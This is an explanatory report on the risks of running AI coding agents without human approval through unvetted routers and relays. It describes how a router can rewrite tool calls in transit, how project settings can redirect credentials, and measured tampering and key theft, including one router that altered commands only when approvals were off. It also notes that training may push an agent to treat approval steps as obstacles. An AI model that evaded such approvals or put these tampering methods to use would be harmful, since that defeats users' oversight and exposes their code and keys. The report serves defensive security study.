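# Risks of running AI agents without human approval on unvetted third-party infrastructure

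## What is an unattended agent session, and whom does it trust?

An AI agent is a program that sends text to a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model returns. Coding agents, the best-known kind, read and edit a project's files, run its tests and install packages, usually on a programmer's own computer and with all the access the programmer has there. The software that runs the loop on the user's side is called the harness. Examples include Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and OpenCode. The model usually runs on a company's servers, and the harness reaches it at a network address called the endpoint.

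Anyone who uses such a program makes two decisions, often without much thought. The first is whether to approve each of the agent's actions or run an unattended session, in which the agent acts without a person approving each action. The second is which endpoint the harness sends its requests to. The user may never have looked into the company that runs that endpoint.

### The loop, through one small task

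Suppose a developer keeps a small invoicing program in a folder on her laptop. One of its tests fails because an invoice total is a cent too low. The folder also holds a settings file with a key to her company's cloud account, because the program uploads finished invoices there. She opens a harness in the folder and types an instruction to fix the test.

1. The harness sends a request to the endpoint. The request contains her instruction, the harness's own standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a shell command.
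2. The endpoint returns a response. Part of it is ordinary text for her to read. The rest is a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and its arguments. Here it is the command that runs the test suite.
3. The harness compares the tool call with its permission mode, the setting that decides which actions need approval. If the action passes, the harness executes it on her laptop.
4. The harness puts the test output into a new request, along with everything that came before. This accumulated text is the context.
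5. The model returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats: read the file with the rounding function, change a line, run the tests again. Once they pass, the model returns text without a tool call and the loop stops.

Only the harness, not the model, acts on the laptop, and it executes the tool calls in the response it receives. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) points out that a coding agent's tool call therefore runs with the developer's own authority, and that if someone alters the call in transit, the agent executes the altered version.

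The task doesn't require the cloud key, but the key is still exposed in two ways. The agent may open the settings file while looking for the cause of the failure, and the key then becomes part of the context and goes to the endpoint with later requests. A command may also read the file directly, because without further restrictions a command can open anything the developer can.

Harnesses differ in how they treat such a file, conventionally named .env. OpenCode prompts for approval before its file-reading tool opens one. Claude Code's automated reviewer lets the agent read the file and send a key to the service it belongs to. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta in mid-2026, that let Codex users add a rule to stop commands from reading the file.

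### From asking every time to never asking

People often confuse two separate controls on an agent, the sandbox and the permission mode. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish between what the agent can touch, which the sandbox controls, and when it must ask, which the permission mode controls. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts a program can reach, and it holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A permission mode only determines whether a person or a program checks an action before it runs.

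Claude Code's Manual mode is at the cautious end. The agent may read files but stops to ask for approval before most edits, shell commands and network connections. Our developer would see perhaps three prompts, for the test run, the edit and the second test run. In May 2026, Cursor deprecated a mode that asked every time, but Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that an empty list of pre-approved actions has the same effect.

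Codex needs fewer approvals by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its usual preset lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, within a sandbox that has no network access. Codex asks only before editing files elsewhere or using the network. On those settings, it could fix the invoicing test from start to finish without asking for approval.

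During 2026, a middle option in which a second model reviews actions in place of a person became the normal one, at least for Claude Code and Cursor. Anthropic's version is auto mode. The company announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode from August 14. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. The second model reviews a command that runs the tests, for example, but not most file reads and edits inside the project.

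Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes three checks, which Cursor applies in order. A call on the user's list of pre-approved actions runs immediately. A shell command that isn't on the list runs in the sandbox if it can work within the sandbox's limits. All other calls go to the reviewing model.

The reviewer in Codex covers fewer actions, and the user has to switch it on. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and actions inside the boundary run without review. The argument for a separate reviewer, according to OpenAI's alignment blog, is that training optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. All three companies warn that their reviewers can make mistakes, and OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

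When a user connects Claude Code to the model through a gateway, recent versions by default request the reviewer's verdict as part of the ordinary model request, so the verdict passes through the same gateway as the tool call it judges. Anthropic says Claude Code refuses an action if the verdict is missing or garbled. That is a sensible safeguard against a faulty gateway, but not necessarily against a dishonest one. Cursor's reviewer runs on Cursor's own servers.

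The most permissive settings require no approval at all. The community calls them "YOLO mode", according to *YOLO Mode*, a post by Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents. The post also lists equivalents in Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The table shows what remains in place in the four harnesses above under the most permissive setting. The Claude Code entry draws on the list in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the OpenCode entry draws on OpenCode's *Permissions*.

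| Harness | Most permissive setting | What can still stop an action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bypassPermissions | The user's own "deny" and "ask" rules; tools that need an answer from the user; connectors that an organisation has set to ask; deletion of critical folders, such as the home folder |
| Codex | Full access | In OpenAI's summary, "No sandbox; no approvals"; an organisation can forbid the setting |
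| Cursor | Run Everything | Separate protections for browser tools, file deletion and files outside the project, which can still require approval |
| OpenCode | The default policy, which allows everything except reading .env files | The user's "deny" rules; an organisation's policies; a scanner that rejects shell commands it cannot safely analyse |

OpenCode's default policy is about as permissive as the others' most permissive setting. It asks before reading .env files, but this rule covers only the file-reading tool. Shell commands that read the same files fall under the general permission.

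When Claude Code asks for approval of a deletion and nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the command so that an unattended session can carry on. But the check recognises only two deletion commands, and recent versions let users turn the prompt off.

If the developer used bypassPermissions mode in the invoicing folder, with no rules of her own, a command that copied the cloud key to a stranger's server would run. None of the remaining checks would apply, because the command deletes nothing and needs no answer from her. Anthropic warns that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and says users should confine it to isolated containers or virtual machines without internet access. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") similarly warns that full access "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

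Codex lets a user turn off approval prompts but keep the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks network access, the same command would fail to send anything. The session is still unattended, but much less dangerous. However, the sandbox doesn't protect a key that has already entered the context, because it restricts the commands the agent runs, not the harness's own traffic to the endpoint.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that most users run coding agents in the highest-autonomy mode. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, published in August 2026, show that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the harness to stop asking about a shell command. The claim that most users run in full bypass is therefore too strong for Claude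 Code, though most have waived some approvals at some time. They do so partly because they approve nearly every prompt they see anyway.

### Who is at the other end

The simplest endpoint is the model developer's own service, where the company that trained the model also produces the response. Large cloud providers resell many of the same models. Claude, for instance, is available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry.

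The remaining kinds put a router between the customer and the provider. A router is a service that receives each request, forwards it and returns the response. "Gateway", "proxy" and "aggregator" mean much the same thing. Xie and colleagues describe how a router works. The customer gets a key from the router. For each request, the router checks that key, picks one of its accounts with the real provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, streams the answer back and records the usage for billing.

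An aggregator is a router that offers models from many providers under one account. OpenRouter, a large one, lists more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu and colleagues, and in some weeks nearly 30% of its traffic has gone to open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. A response may therefore come from a hosting company the user has never heard of.

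A self-hosted gateway does the same job on an organisation's own machines. The operator is then the user's own organisation, but the software comes from a third party. The most popular open-source gateway, LiteLLM, has about 40,000 stars on GitHub and more than 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. Automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people use it.

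Last comes the relay, a router that resells access to commercial models, often far below list price and without the model developer's permission.

These can all look alike to the harness. Routers have an interface compatible with the provider's, so a user can switch an unmodified harness between them by changing the address. In Claude Code, this takes one setting, and Anthropic documents equivalent settings for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services. The harness also cannot detect whether a router has returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

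People have good reasons to use an intermediary. If a team of twenty developers uses models from four providers, with a separate key for each person and provider, the company has eighty keys to issue, track and cancel. With a gateway, each developer has a single key, the providers' keys stay on the gateway, and the company gets one bill, one record of who used what, and a spending limit for each person. If a provider goes down, the gateway can send requests to another. Fu and colleagues also cite lower cost and the freedom to change models without changing how anyone works. A company that takes security seriously might well want a gateway for the control it gives.

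### What "unvetted" means, and the two missing checks

A service is unvetted when the user has not checked who operates it, how it handles data and where it sends requests next. For example, the user may not know which company runs the service or from which country, or whether it stores requests and for how long. The user also may not know whether it sends requests directly to the model's developer, to a host it chooses at the time, or to another router.

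"Unvetted" describes what the user knows about the operator, not whether the operator is honest. Even a famous aggregator is unvetted for a user who never read its terms. If the user's own security team set up and maintains a gateway, that gateway is vetted, however obscure it is.

Bad instructions can also come from sources other than the endpoint. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a downloaded package, and the model follows it as an instruction. Fu and colleagues distinguish this from router tampering by where the interference happens. Prompt injection affects what the model writes, whereas a router can change the response after the model has written it. Neither a trustworthy endpoint nor a model that resists every injection therefore guarantees protection against both.

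Theft is harder to notice than tampering, because a copied key still works for its owner. One way to detect theft is to plant a canary credential, a fake key whose use shows that someone has read it. If the key in the invoicing folder were a canary, it would open nothing, and the first attempt to use it would reveal the theft.

Someone can check an action before it runs on the developer's laptop, and someone can check where the instruction comes from before relying on that source. An unattended session drops the check on the action or hands it to a second model. With an unvetted endpoint, nobody has checked the source. Either check can partly make up for the lack of the other, since a developer who reads every command may notice a strange one, whoever sent it, and a well-run endpoint is unlikely to be the source of one. Without both checks, a tool call can pass from a stranger's server to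 her shell without a person having looked at the call or the server.

By default, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an agent from launching another agent loop that runs without human approval or a sandbox, and from redirecting an API address to a third-party host that doesn't fit the task. But the developer can do both herself in the settings before the session starts.

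## What can the operator of the endpoint see and change?

Suppose the developer turns approvals off, points her harness at a cheap relay and asks the harness to fix the invoicing test. Her connection to the relay is encrypted, which stops anyone else on the network from reading or changing the traffic. The relay can still do both, because the encryption ends there.

### Two encrypted connections, with readable text between them

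Web services normally protect traffic with transport layer security (TLS), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". TLS stops outsiders from reading or altering traffic between a laptop and a server, and confirms that the server belongs to the address the laptop asked for. It does not restrict what the server does with the traffic afterwards.

The harness's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and sends it to the model provider over a second encrypted connection. The response returns by the same route. Xie and colleagues stress that the whole exchange is therefore readable inside the router while a request is in progress.

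Routers need to read some of the traffic they carry. For example, a router can't choose a provider without knowing which model the customer wants. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that full encryption between harness and provider would hide the fields a router needs.

Stricter versions of TLS don't help, whether the harness accepts only one particular certificate or both sides must prove their identity. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), these measures confirm that the harness has reached the router the user chose, but not that the router passed the response on unchanged.

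The model developer can also read everything, since its service has to run the model on the text. A router gives at least one more company the same access. Adding a router is easy. Luo and colleagues examined 25 popular agents and chat programs and found that 23 let users supply their own key or endpoint, though this figure doesn't measure how many people do so.

### What the relay can read

The relay's operator sees little of the invoicing task at first and more with each request. The first test run adds its output, which usually includes file paths, error messages and a few lines of source code. By default, Claude Code reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output, according to Anthropic, and a user can raise the limit to 150,000. Later requests add the file with the rounding function, then the edit, then the output of the second test run. Since the context accumulates, the final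 request of a short session like this one contains nearly all of it.

If the agent has read the settings file, the relay also receives the cloud key. Keys have recognisable formats, so the operator could search for them automatically. If she had used real invoices as test data, the operator could also read her customers' names and addresses.

Each request also carries a credential that identifies the account to charge. It is in a header, a line of technical information sent alongside the context. With a relay, the credential is normally a key that the relay issued, so the operator learns nothing new from it.

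The risk is greater when a harness sends a credential to a company that didn't issue it. For a time, when Claude Code sent usage statistics to Anthropic, it included keys that users had set up for third-party gateways. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* that the version released on 25 August 2026 fixed this and sends each credential only to its own host.

If an operator only copies conversations, the developer can't detect it from the responses. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays but could not establish whether any of them stored conversations, because a relay can do so and still return correct answers. If the developer became suspicious, she could replace the cloud key, but she couldn't take back the source code.

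### What the relay can change

The relay can rewrite the instructions in a request, choose a different model or change the settings that control how the model generates text. It can also edit the response, including the fields that report which model answered and how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) the request used. The customer therefore can't rely on the model name or the invoice to verify what they received.

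Some alterations are part of normal service. Wu and colleagues mention relays that convert between formats, return a stored answer or switch to a substitute model that the customer has accepted. A difference between what the provider sent and what the customer received therefore does not prove dishonesty.

Tool calls matter most, because the harness acts on them. Over a direct connection, TLS prevents anyone from altering the provider's response in transit. A router between the provider and the agent can alter the response, and the agent executes whatever version the router delivers.

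In the invoicing task, r contains the command that runs the tests. The relay could deliver an r′ that keeps the text the developer reads but changes the command. With approvals off, the harness would run the changed command.

A digital signature could reveal that a tool call had been altered. The provider would use a secret key to compute a code from the tool call, and the harness would check that code. If anyone had changed the call, the check would fail. But *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reported that no provider enforced this kind of integrity between the model and the user's side. There are proposals for signed responses and for routers that can prove which code they run.

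Harnesses don't check where a tool call came from. Liu and colleagues built a router and tested it with four harnesses (OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code), sending 1,000 requests through each one for each kind of tampering. None of the four verified the response, according to Crosley. All the altered commands arrived in a valid format, as did 99.6% of the calls in which the router had replaced the name of a software package. These figures measure only whether the harnesses accepted the format. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the commands from running.

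Without a signature, the harness can check whether a tool call is well formed and whether the user's rules allow it, but not whether the model wrote it. Resending the request wouldn't show this either, because it would go through the same router, and models often answer the same request differently.

An altered call doesn't have to look suspicious. In an experiment on real bugs in Django, a Python web framework, Luo and colleagues changed the model's fixes in transit to introduce a security weakness. In 69.0% of cases, the weakness got through and the public tests still passed. So if the invoicing test passes, the developer knows the total is right but still can't tell whether the model wrote the edit.

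A router can bypass restrictions that exist only as instructions to the model. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent is supposed to read and propose changes but not make any. Fu and colleagues found that this restriction works through the prompt, so a tool call that a router inserted still ran.

The operator can also change tool calls to obtain data that the agent would not otherwise have sent. If r′ contains a call to open the settings file, the harness sends the file's contents, including the cloud key, to the relay in the next request. To prevent this, a sandbox would have to block access to the file, not just to the network. The operator still can't browse the laptop at will, because everything it obtains has to pass through the harness, subject to the permission mode and sandbox in use.

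Luo and colleagues call the lack of a link between an executed action and its source the "response-path integrity gap". In their view, a user who sets up a relay agrees to let it read the traffic, but not to let it decide what runs. Current harnesses don't let the user grant the first permission without the second. The problem exists even with honest relays, because their operators could still decide what runs. Liu and colleagues caught a few operators doing this.

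Xie, Luo, Fu and their colleagues all assume that the model provider is honest. That assumption fails if the unvetted endpoint is a little-known host that runs an open-weight model itself. Such a host produces the response r itself, so it has no need to alter r afterwards, and its signature would confirm only that r came from the host.

### Why this is neither a network attack nor prompt injection

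All three kinds of attack can end with the same harmful command on the developer's laptop. They differ in what the attacker needs and in where the command first appears.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the provider produces | What the agent executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the network | A way to defeat the encrypted connection, such as a forged certificate | An honest r | An altered r′ |
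| Prompt injection | Planted text that the model reads and follows | A harmful r | The same r |
| Tampering by the router | Only the position the user has given the router | An honest r | An altered r′ |

The router doesn't have to break any encryption, whereas someone attacking the connection from a café's wireless network has to defeat TLS, which is hard. Cryptographers often design protocols to withstand a Dolev–Yao attacker, an imaginary opponent who can read, block and replace every message. Luo and colleagues observe that a router has these powers in reality, with the user's permission.

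Prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted instructions. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, which can make the model's response safer but has no effect on changes the operator makes to that response afterwards. In tests on ASB, a benchmark for agents, Luo and colleagues misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks by rewriting one field of the response, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. The prompt injection figure should fall as models become more resistant, but better models won't reduce the figure for rewritten responses.

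A router can also carry out prompt injection by adding text to the request before it reaches the model. The model would then produce a harmful response, and a signature on that response would still be valid. A complete defence therefore has to protect the request as well as the response, and Luo and colleagues propose one that protects both.

The distinction also matters when investigating an incident. If prompt injection caused the harm, the planted text should be somewhere in the session's context, and the model itself wrote the harmful call. If the router caused it, any record at the provider contains r, while the log on the laptop contains r′. Comparing the two would reveal the change, but the account with the provider belongs to the relay, so the developer normally can't obtain the provider's record.

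### Every further hop has the same powers

A request can pass through several relays before it reaches the provider. In an example Crosley takes from Liu and colleagues, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four companies, from the reseller to the provider, decrypt the request and can read all of it.

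Each of the three intermediaries can change the response on its way back, so one dishonest or compromised router is enough to make r′ differ from r. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that the others can't detect the change because they have nothing to compare the response with. Wu and colleagues add that even when a problem is visible in the final response, it may be impossible to tell from that response which intermediary caused it.

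The developer sets only the first address and can't see the rest of the route. Checking the first operator is therefore of limited use unless it can tell her where her requests go next, and even an honest reseller may not know the full route.

### When a changed setting chooses the endpoint

The developer in this example chose her relay, but the endpoint is a configuration value that someone else may be able to change. In Claude Code the value is ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which exists so that organisations can use their own gateways. A settings file in a project folder can set it, and programmers often download and share project folders.

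In Claude Code versions earlier than 2.0.65, a malicious project could use this file to redirect the program's requests, along with the user's API key, before the program asked whether the user trusted the folder. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reported the flaw for the security company Check Point, which worked with Anthropic on the fixes. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published its notice, *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, on 21 January 2026. The notice includes GitHub's severity score of 5.3, or medium.

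Check Point used the word "critical" to describe this flaw together with another that let a project run commands on the user's machine. It also warned that an attacker with one stolen key could read, change or delete colleagues' files in a shared workspace and run up costs.

Anthropic's fix put the trust question before the first request. According to Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2 August 2026), the fix left two openings.

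Trust extends to every folder inside a trusted one, and Claude Code did not ask the user to confirm that trust again when a project's settings changed. A project that a developer trusted months ago could therefore redirect her session after a routine update. Many unattended sessions, including those in automated build systems, run in scripted mode, which never shows a trust question.

Backslash tested the first opening on version 2.1.220 with its own server, which received three requests containing the user's sign-in token. All six versions Backslash sampled, from 2.1.152 to 2.1.220, forwarded the token to a changed address. This was a demonstration with test credentials, not an observed attack.

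In this case the endpoint receives a credential it didn't issue, the developer's sign-in token. Whoever holds the token can use the model as the developer, read her account profile, upload files and open new Claude Code sessions in her name. They can't create new API keys, so Backslash Security says the theft stops short of an account takeover. The server also receives the context and can write the response itself instead of altering one from the model.

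Anthropic classed the report as "Informative", arguing that a command-line program is supposed to read the settings of the shell that starts it, and that anyone who can change those settings already controls the machine. Backslash accepts this argument for shell settings. The argument is much weaker for a project's settings file, because an attacker can change that file by getting a contribution accepted into a shared project, without access to the developer's computer.

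Backslash suggests that Claude Code should show the user the destination and require consent before sending a credential to a non-standard address. This would help a developer at her keyboard, but nobody can answer a prompt during a scripted run, so there the program would have to refuse unfamiliar addresses by default. Backslash also says it separately disclosed a similar weakness in Cursor.

Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* that version 2.1.251, released on 28 August, began requiring approval for custom headers that carry credentials or affect routing, and stopped project files from setting certain variables. The variables Ishikawa lists determine where Claude Code keeps its configuration and temporary files, and do not include the endpoint.

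Gateways have the same weak point on their connection to the provider. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-84377, that let any logged-in user redirect an outgoing request to a server of their choice. The gateway then sent its own provider key to that server. This is worse than losing one developer's token, because a whole team may depend on the gateway's key. LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in nine release lines, from 1.88.6 to 1.96.2, with the fixes available from 9 August.

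In November, Anthropic removed one possible cause of redirection from its own gateway. When the gateway connects to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services, it now ignores environment variables that set the endpoint, and an operator who wants a different address has to enter it in the gateway's configuration (Anthropic, 2026, release notes for 9 November).

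## How often do relays tamper, steal or substitute models?

The developer in the invoicing example chose her relay because it was cheap. Relay operators can charge far less than the model developers, and some of the ways they keep prices low harm their customers.

### The market and its prices

Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, ranks relays by their median discount from official prices. The largest discount was 97.8%, and all of the top ten were at least 94%. One package offered Anthropic credit with a list price of $3,333 for 425 yuan. Lenhard gives the rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but that can't be right, because the buyer pays about 0.13 yuan, or less than two US cents, for each dollar of credit.

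Many relay customers live in mainland China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that developers there still want US models because those models are better at coding. Relays also accept Chinese payment methods and offer many models through one account. Researchers use relays too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 relays to 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places where access is restricted.

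Resellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that an occupant of one Beijing office building said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other US models. The model developers' terms forbid reselling keys, and *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) calls the sales to China illegal.

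Estimates of the market's size differ by a factor of more than seven, sometimes within one article. Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, gives the larger number in its headline and "over 10,800" in its summary. Both figures come from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for threats. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later grew to more than 80,000. Markovic doesn't explain how much of the increase came from new relays rather than further searching.

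The smaller count, of 10,867 relays, is better documented. Of these, 9,456 ran a free program called sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Neither count is the number of businesses, since one operator can run many servers and another might run a single server for a few friends.

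Customers often have little information for vetting an operator. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services they studied, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time they wrote the paper.

### How an operator can afford a 95% discount

Part of the saving comes from several customers sharing each account that the relay holds with the model developer. According to Markovic, sub2api can also turn subscriptions into API access. A subscription has a flat fee, while the API charges for every token, so an operator who fills a subscription to its limits with several people's work can charge each of them much less than the API price.

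Other accounts cost the operator even less. Team Cymru reports that the merchants who supply these accounts exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials. Lenhard, who used to work on an AI gateway, saw people create accounts in bulk to collect its free credit and later abuse its support chatbot. An operator who buys stolen accounts may also misuse a customer's cloud key.

Relay operators can also make money by selling their customers' data. Model companies can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and US security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were doing this on a large scale. A relay that keeps its logs has the requests and the stronger model's answers needed for this training.

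There is less evidence that relays sell these logs. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 GB and downloading 1.4 GB, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic says this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but the researchers couldn't read the traffic. Ordinary coding agents would produce a similar pattern, because they send the whole context with each request and often receive only a short tool call in return.

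The operator can also save money by selling one model and delivering a cheaper one, and researchers have measured this directly.

### The Chinese ministry's warning

On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-intelligence, published a notice titled *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* ("'AI relay stations': guard against the risks"). The ministry acknowledges that relays are cheap and convenient, but it warns of four dangers. Some relays keep users' data without proper encryption, and some sell it to other model companies for training. Some pass off a weaker model as a better one. Some contain backdoors through which criminals can plant malicious code, steal account keys and cloud credentials, or take remote control of a user's device. Some send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires.

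The ministry advised people to use authorised platforms, remove sensitive details before sending anything, replace their keys regularly and stop at once if they noticed unexplained charges. Removing sensitive details is hard with an agent, because the agent chooses which files to read as it works.

The notice names no relay and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common any of these practices are. The ministry also has its own reasons to discourage services that carry Chinese data to US companies. Still, independent researchers had already caught relays using stolen cloud keys and planting malicious code, two of the practices the notice lists, and had found evidence of a third, substituting weaker models.

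The notice brought no new penalties for operators. It referred to a national campaign that China's internet regulator had recently begun against abuses of AI applications, and asked the public to report relays suspected of stealing state secrets. The trade continued. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong connected to one cluster of 304 relays in the United States, according to Markovic. In October, The Information found the resellers in the Beijing office building.

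### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues published the main study of tampering and theft in April 2026. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

According to Crosley, the researchers tested each router by registering an account and connecting a sandboxed coding agent. The agent worked on randomly selected tasks involving shell commands, package installation and file changes. The researchers executed every tool call the router returned and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possibly malicious and confirmed malicious.

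The researchers counted a router as tampering only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. To detect theft, they let canary keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, pass through the routers and watched for anyone using them. They also planted the key to an Ethereum wallet that held a little money.

| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
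|---|---|---|
| Rewrote tool calls into an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions (included in the row above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a canary cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other tampered only when a session appeared to run without approvals and the project was written in the Rust or Go programming language. Its operator evidently chose sessions in which nobody would notice a strange command. A customer who tested the second router for a week with approvals on would have received altered commands only after turning approvals off.

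The wallet held less than $50, which the researchers had planted to see whether anyone would take it. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, refers to "real cryptocurrency theft". The phrase is accurate, but the victims were the researchers themselves. Press coverage has mentioned a far larger cryptocurrency loss in connection with the study, but these counts don't include that loss, and the measured theft doesn't confirm it.

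### What the 2.1% figure can support

Nine tampering routers out of 428 is 2.1%. If that rate applied to every router a person might choose, and each choice were independent, the chance that at least one of five routers tampers would be

1 − (1 − 0.021)⁵ ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%. For twenty routers it would be about 35%. Someone who keeps switching to whichever relay is cheapest that month could reach twenty fairly quickly.

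Theft was more common than tampering. Seventeen free routers, or 4.3% of the free group, used a canary key, so picking five free routers at random gives about a 20% chance of including at least one of them. Between 18 and 27 of the 428 routers (4.2% to 6.3%) did at least one of the things listed in the table. The minimum is 18 because the paid router that tampered can't be one of the 17 free ones, and the maximum of 27 assumes that no router did more than one of these things.

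These percentages can't be applied to routers in general. Liu and colleagues collected routers they could find and buy, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. They excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, and two open-source programs, sub2api and new-api, dominated the free group. The sample therefore doesn't represent companies' own gateways or large aggregators. It also doesn't show what share of users or requests the tampering affected, because each router counted equally, however many customers it had. For these reasons, about 1,700 (2.1% of Team Cymru's 80,000 servers) would be a poor estimate of the number of tampering relays.

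The routers may not be independent either. Several resellers can buy from the same supplier, and if that supplier alters responses, they all appear to tamper. Five routers from one marketplace might therefore represent only one or two separate sources of risk.

The sample of paid routers is too small to show much. Its rate of one in 28 (3.6%) is higher than the 2.0% among free routers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of stolen cloud keys in the paid group is also weak evidence that paid routers are safer. Even if they used canary keys as often as free routers did, a sample of 28 would include no router that used one about 30% of the time.

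Other features of the study make the counts too low. The researchers could detect only the triggers that their tests set off, and they acknowledge that routers may have others. They could not detect operators who copied a canary key but never used it, or who copied source code instead of keys. Their definition of tampering also excludes routers that quietly weaken the code the model writes, as Luo and colleagues did in their experiment on Django. The 2.1% figure is best read as a minimum for the routers in this sample.

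Wu and colleagues looked for malicious additions in a different group of relays and confirmed none in 3,332 responses. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 2.1% of relays tamper, a sample of 20 would include no tampering relay about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose relays with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent isolated requests without real credentials. Such requests would not have triggered the router that acted only on unattended Rust or Go projects.

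The researchers did find a smaller irregularity in four relays, which returned tool calls even though the requests had disabled them. One relay accounted for 24 of the 30 calls. The official services never did this. The calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They could not tell whether the relays had altered the responses or a model had ignored the setting. Either way, an agent's harness can't rely on the endpoint to respect a ban on tool calls and has to reject disallowed calls itself.

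### Leaked keys and decoy relays

Even an honest operator can expose customers, because of where the relay gets its access or how badly it protects its server. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on this.

In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions that the researchers could see, at least one of which contained several credentials. They couldn't always tell whether the key had been used by a relay operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain of relays. In each case, the key's owner could read the work of strangers who were unaware that the owner existed.

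A stolen key may put relay customers at risk as well as its owner. A customer whose requests run on a stolen key may be exposed to both the relay operator and the key's owner.

In the second experiment, the researchers set up decoy relays with known security flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, though many of these were probably automated scans. More seriously, other people began using the decoys as links in working relay chains, and about two billion tokens of real traffic passed through them.

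That traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and it exposed 99 different credentials, though a few careless projects may account for many of them. The researchers could have inserted a command in all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was already running without approvals, so a simple altered command would have been enough without a hidden trigger. According to Crosley, the researchers kept only aggregate data and scrambled identifiers.

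The 91% is far above the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that, by Anthropic's count, started in bypassPermissions mode. But the two figures cover different harnesses and different people, and 440 sessions from one set of decoys can't represent all Codex users. People who buy access from an unknown reseller may plausibly also be quicker to turn off approvals, but these data can't confirm it. The sessions do show that people run agents unattended on unvetted endpoints, and that in some places this is normal.

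The decoys also show why counting dishonest operators understates the danger. In those sessions, relays upstream of the users had routed traffic to the researchers' servers, which none of the users had chosen. A malicious owner of the same servers could have taken the 99 credentials and sent commands to hundreds of machines.

### Did the customer get the model they paid for?

Researchers can't see which model a relay used to answer, so they send the same questions to the relay and to the official service and compare the answers. Three audits have done this in different ways.

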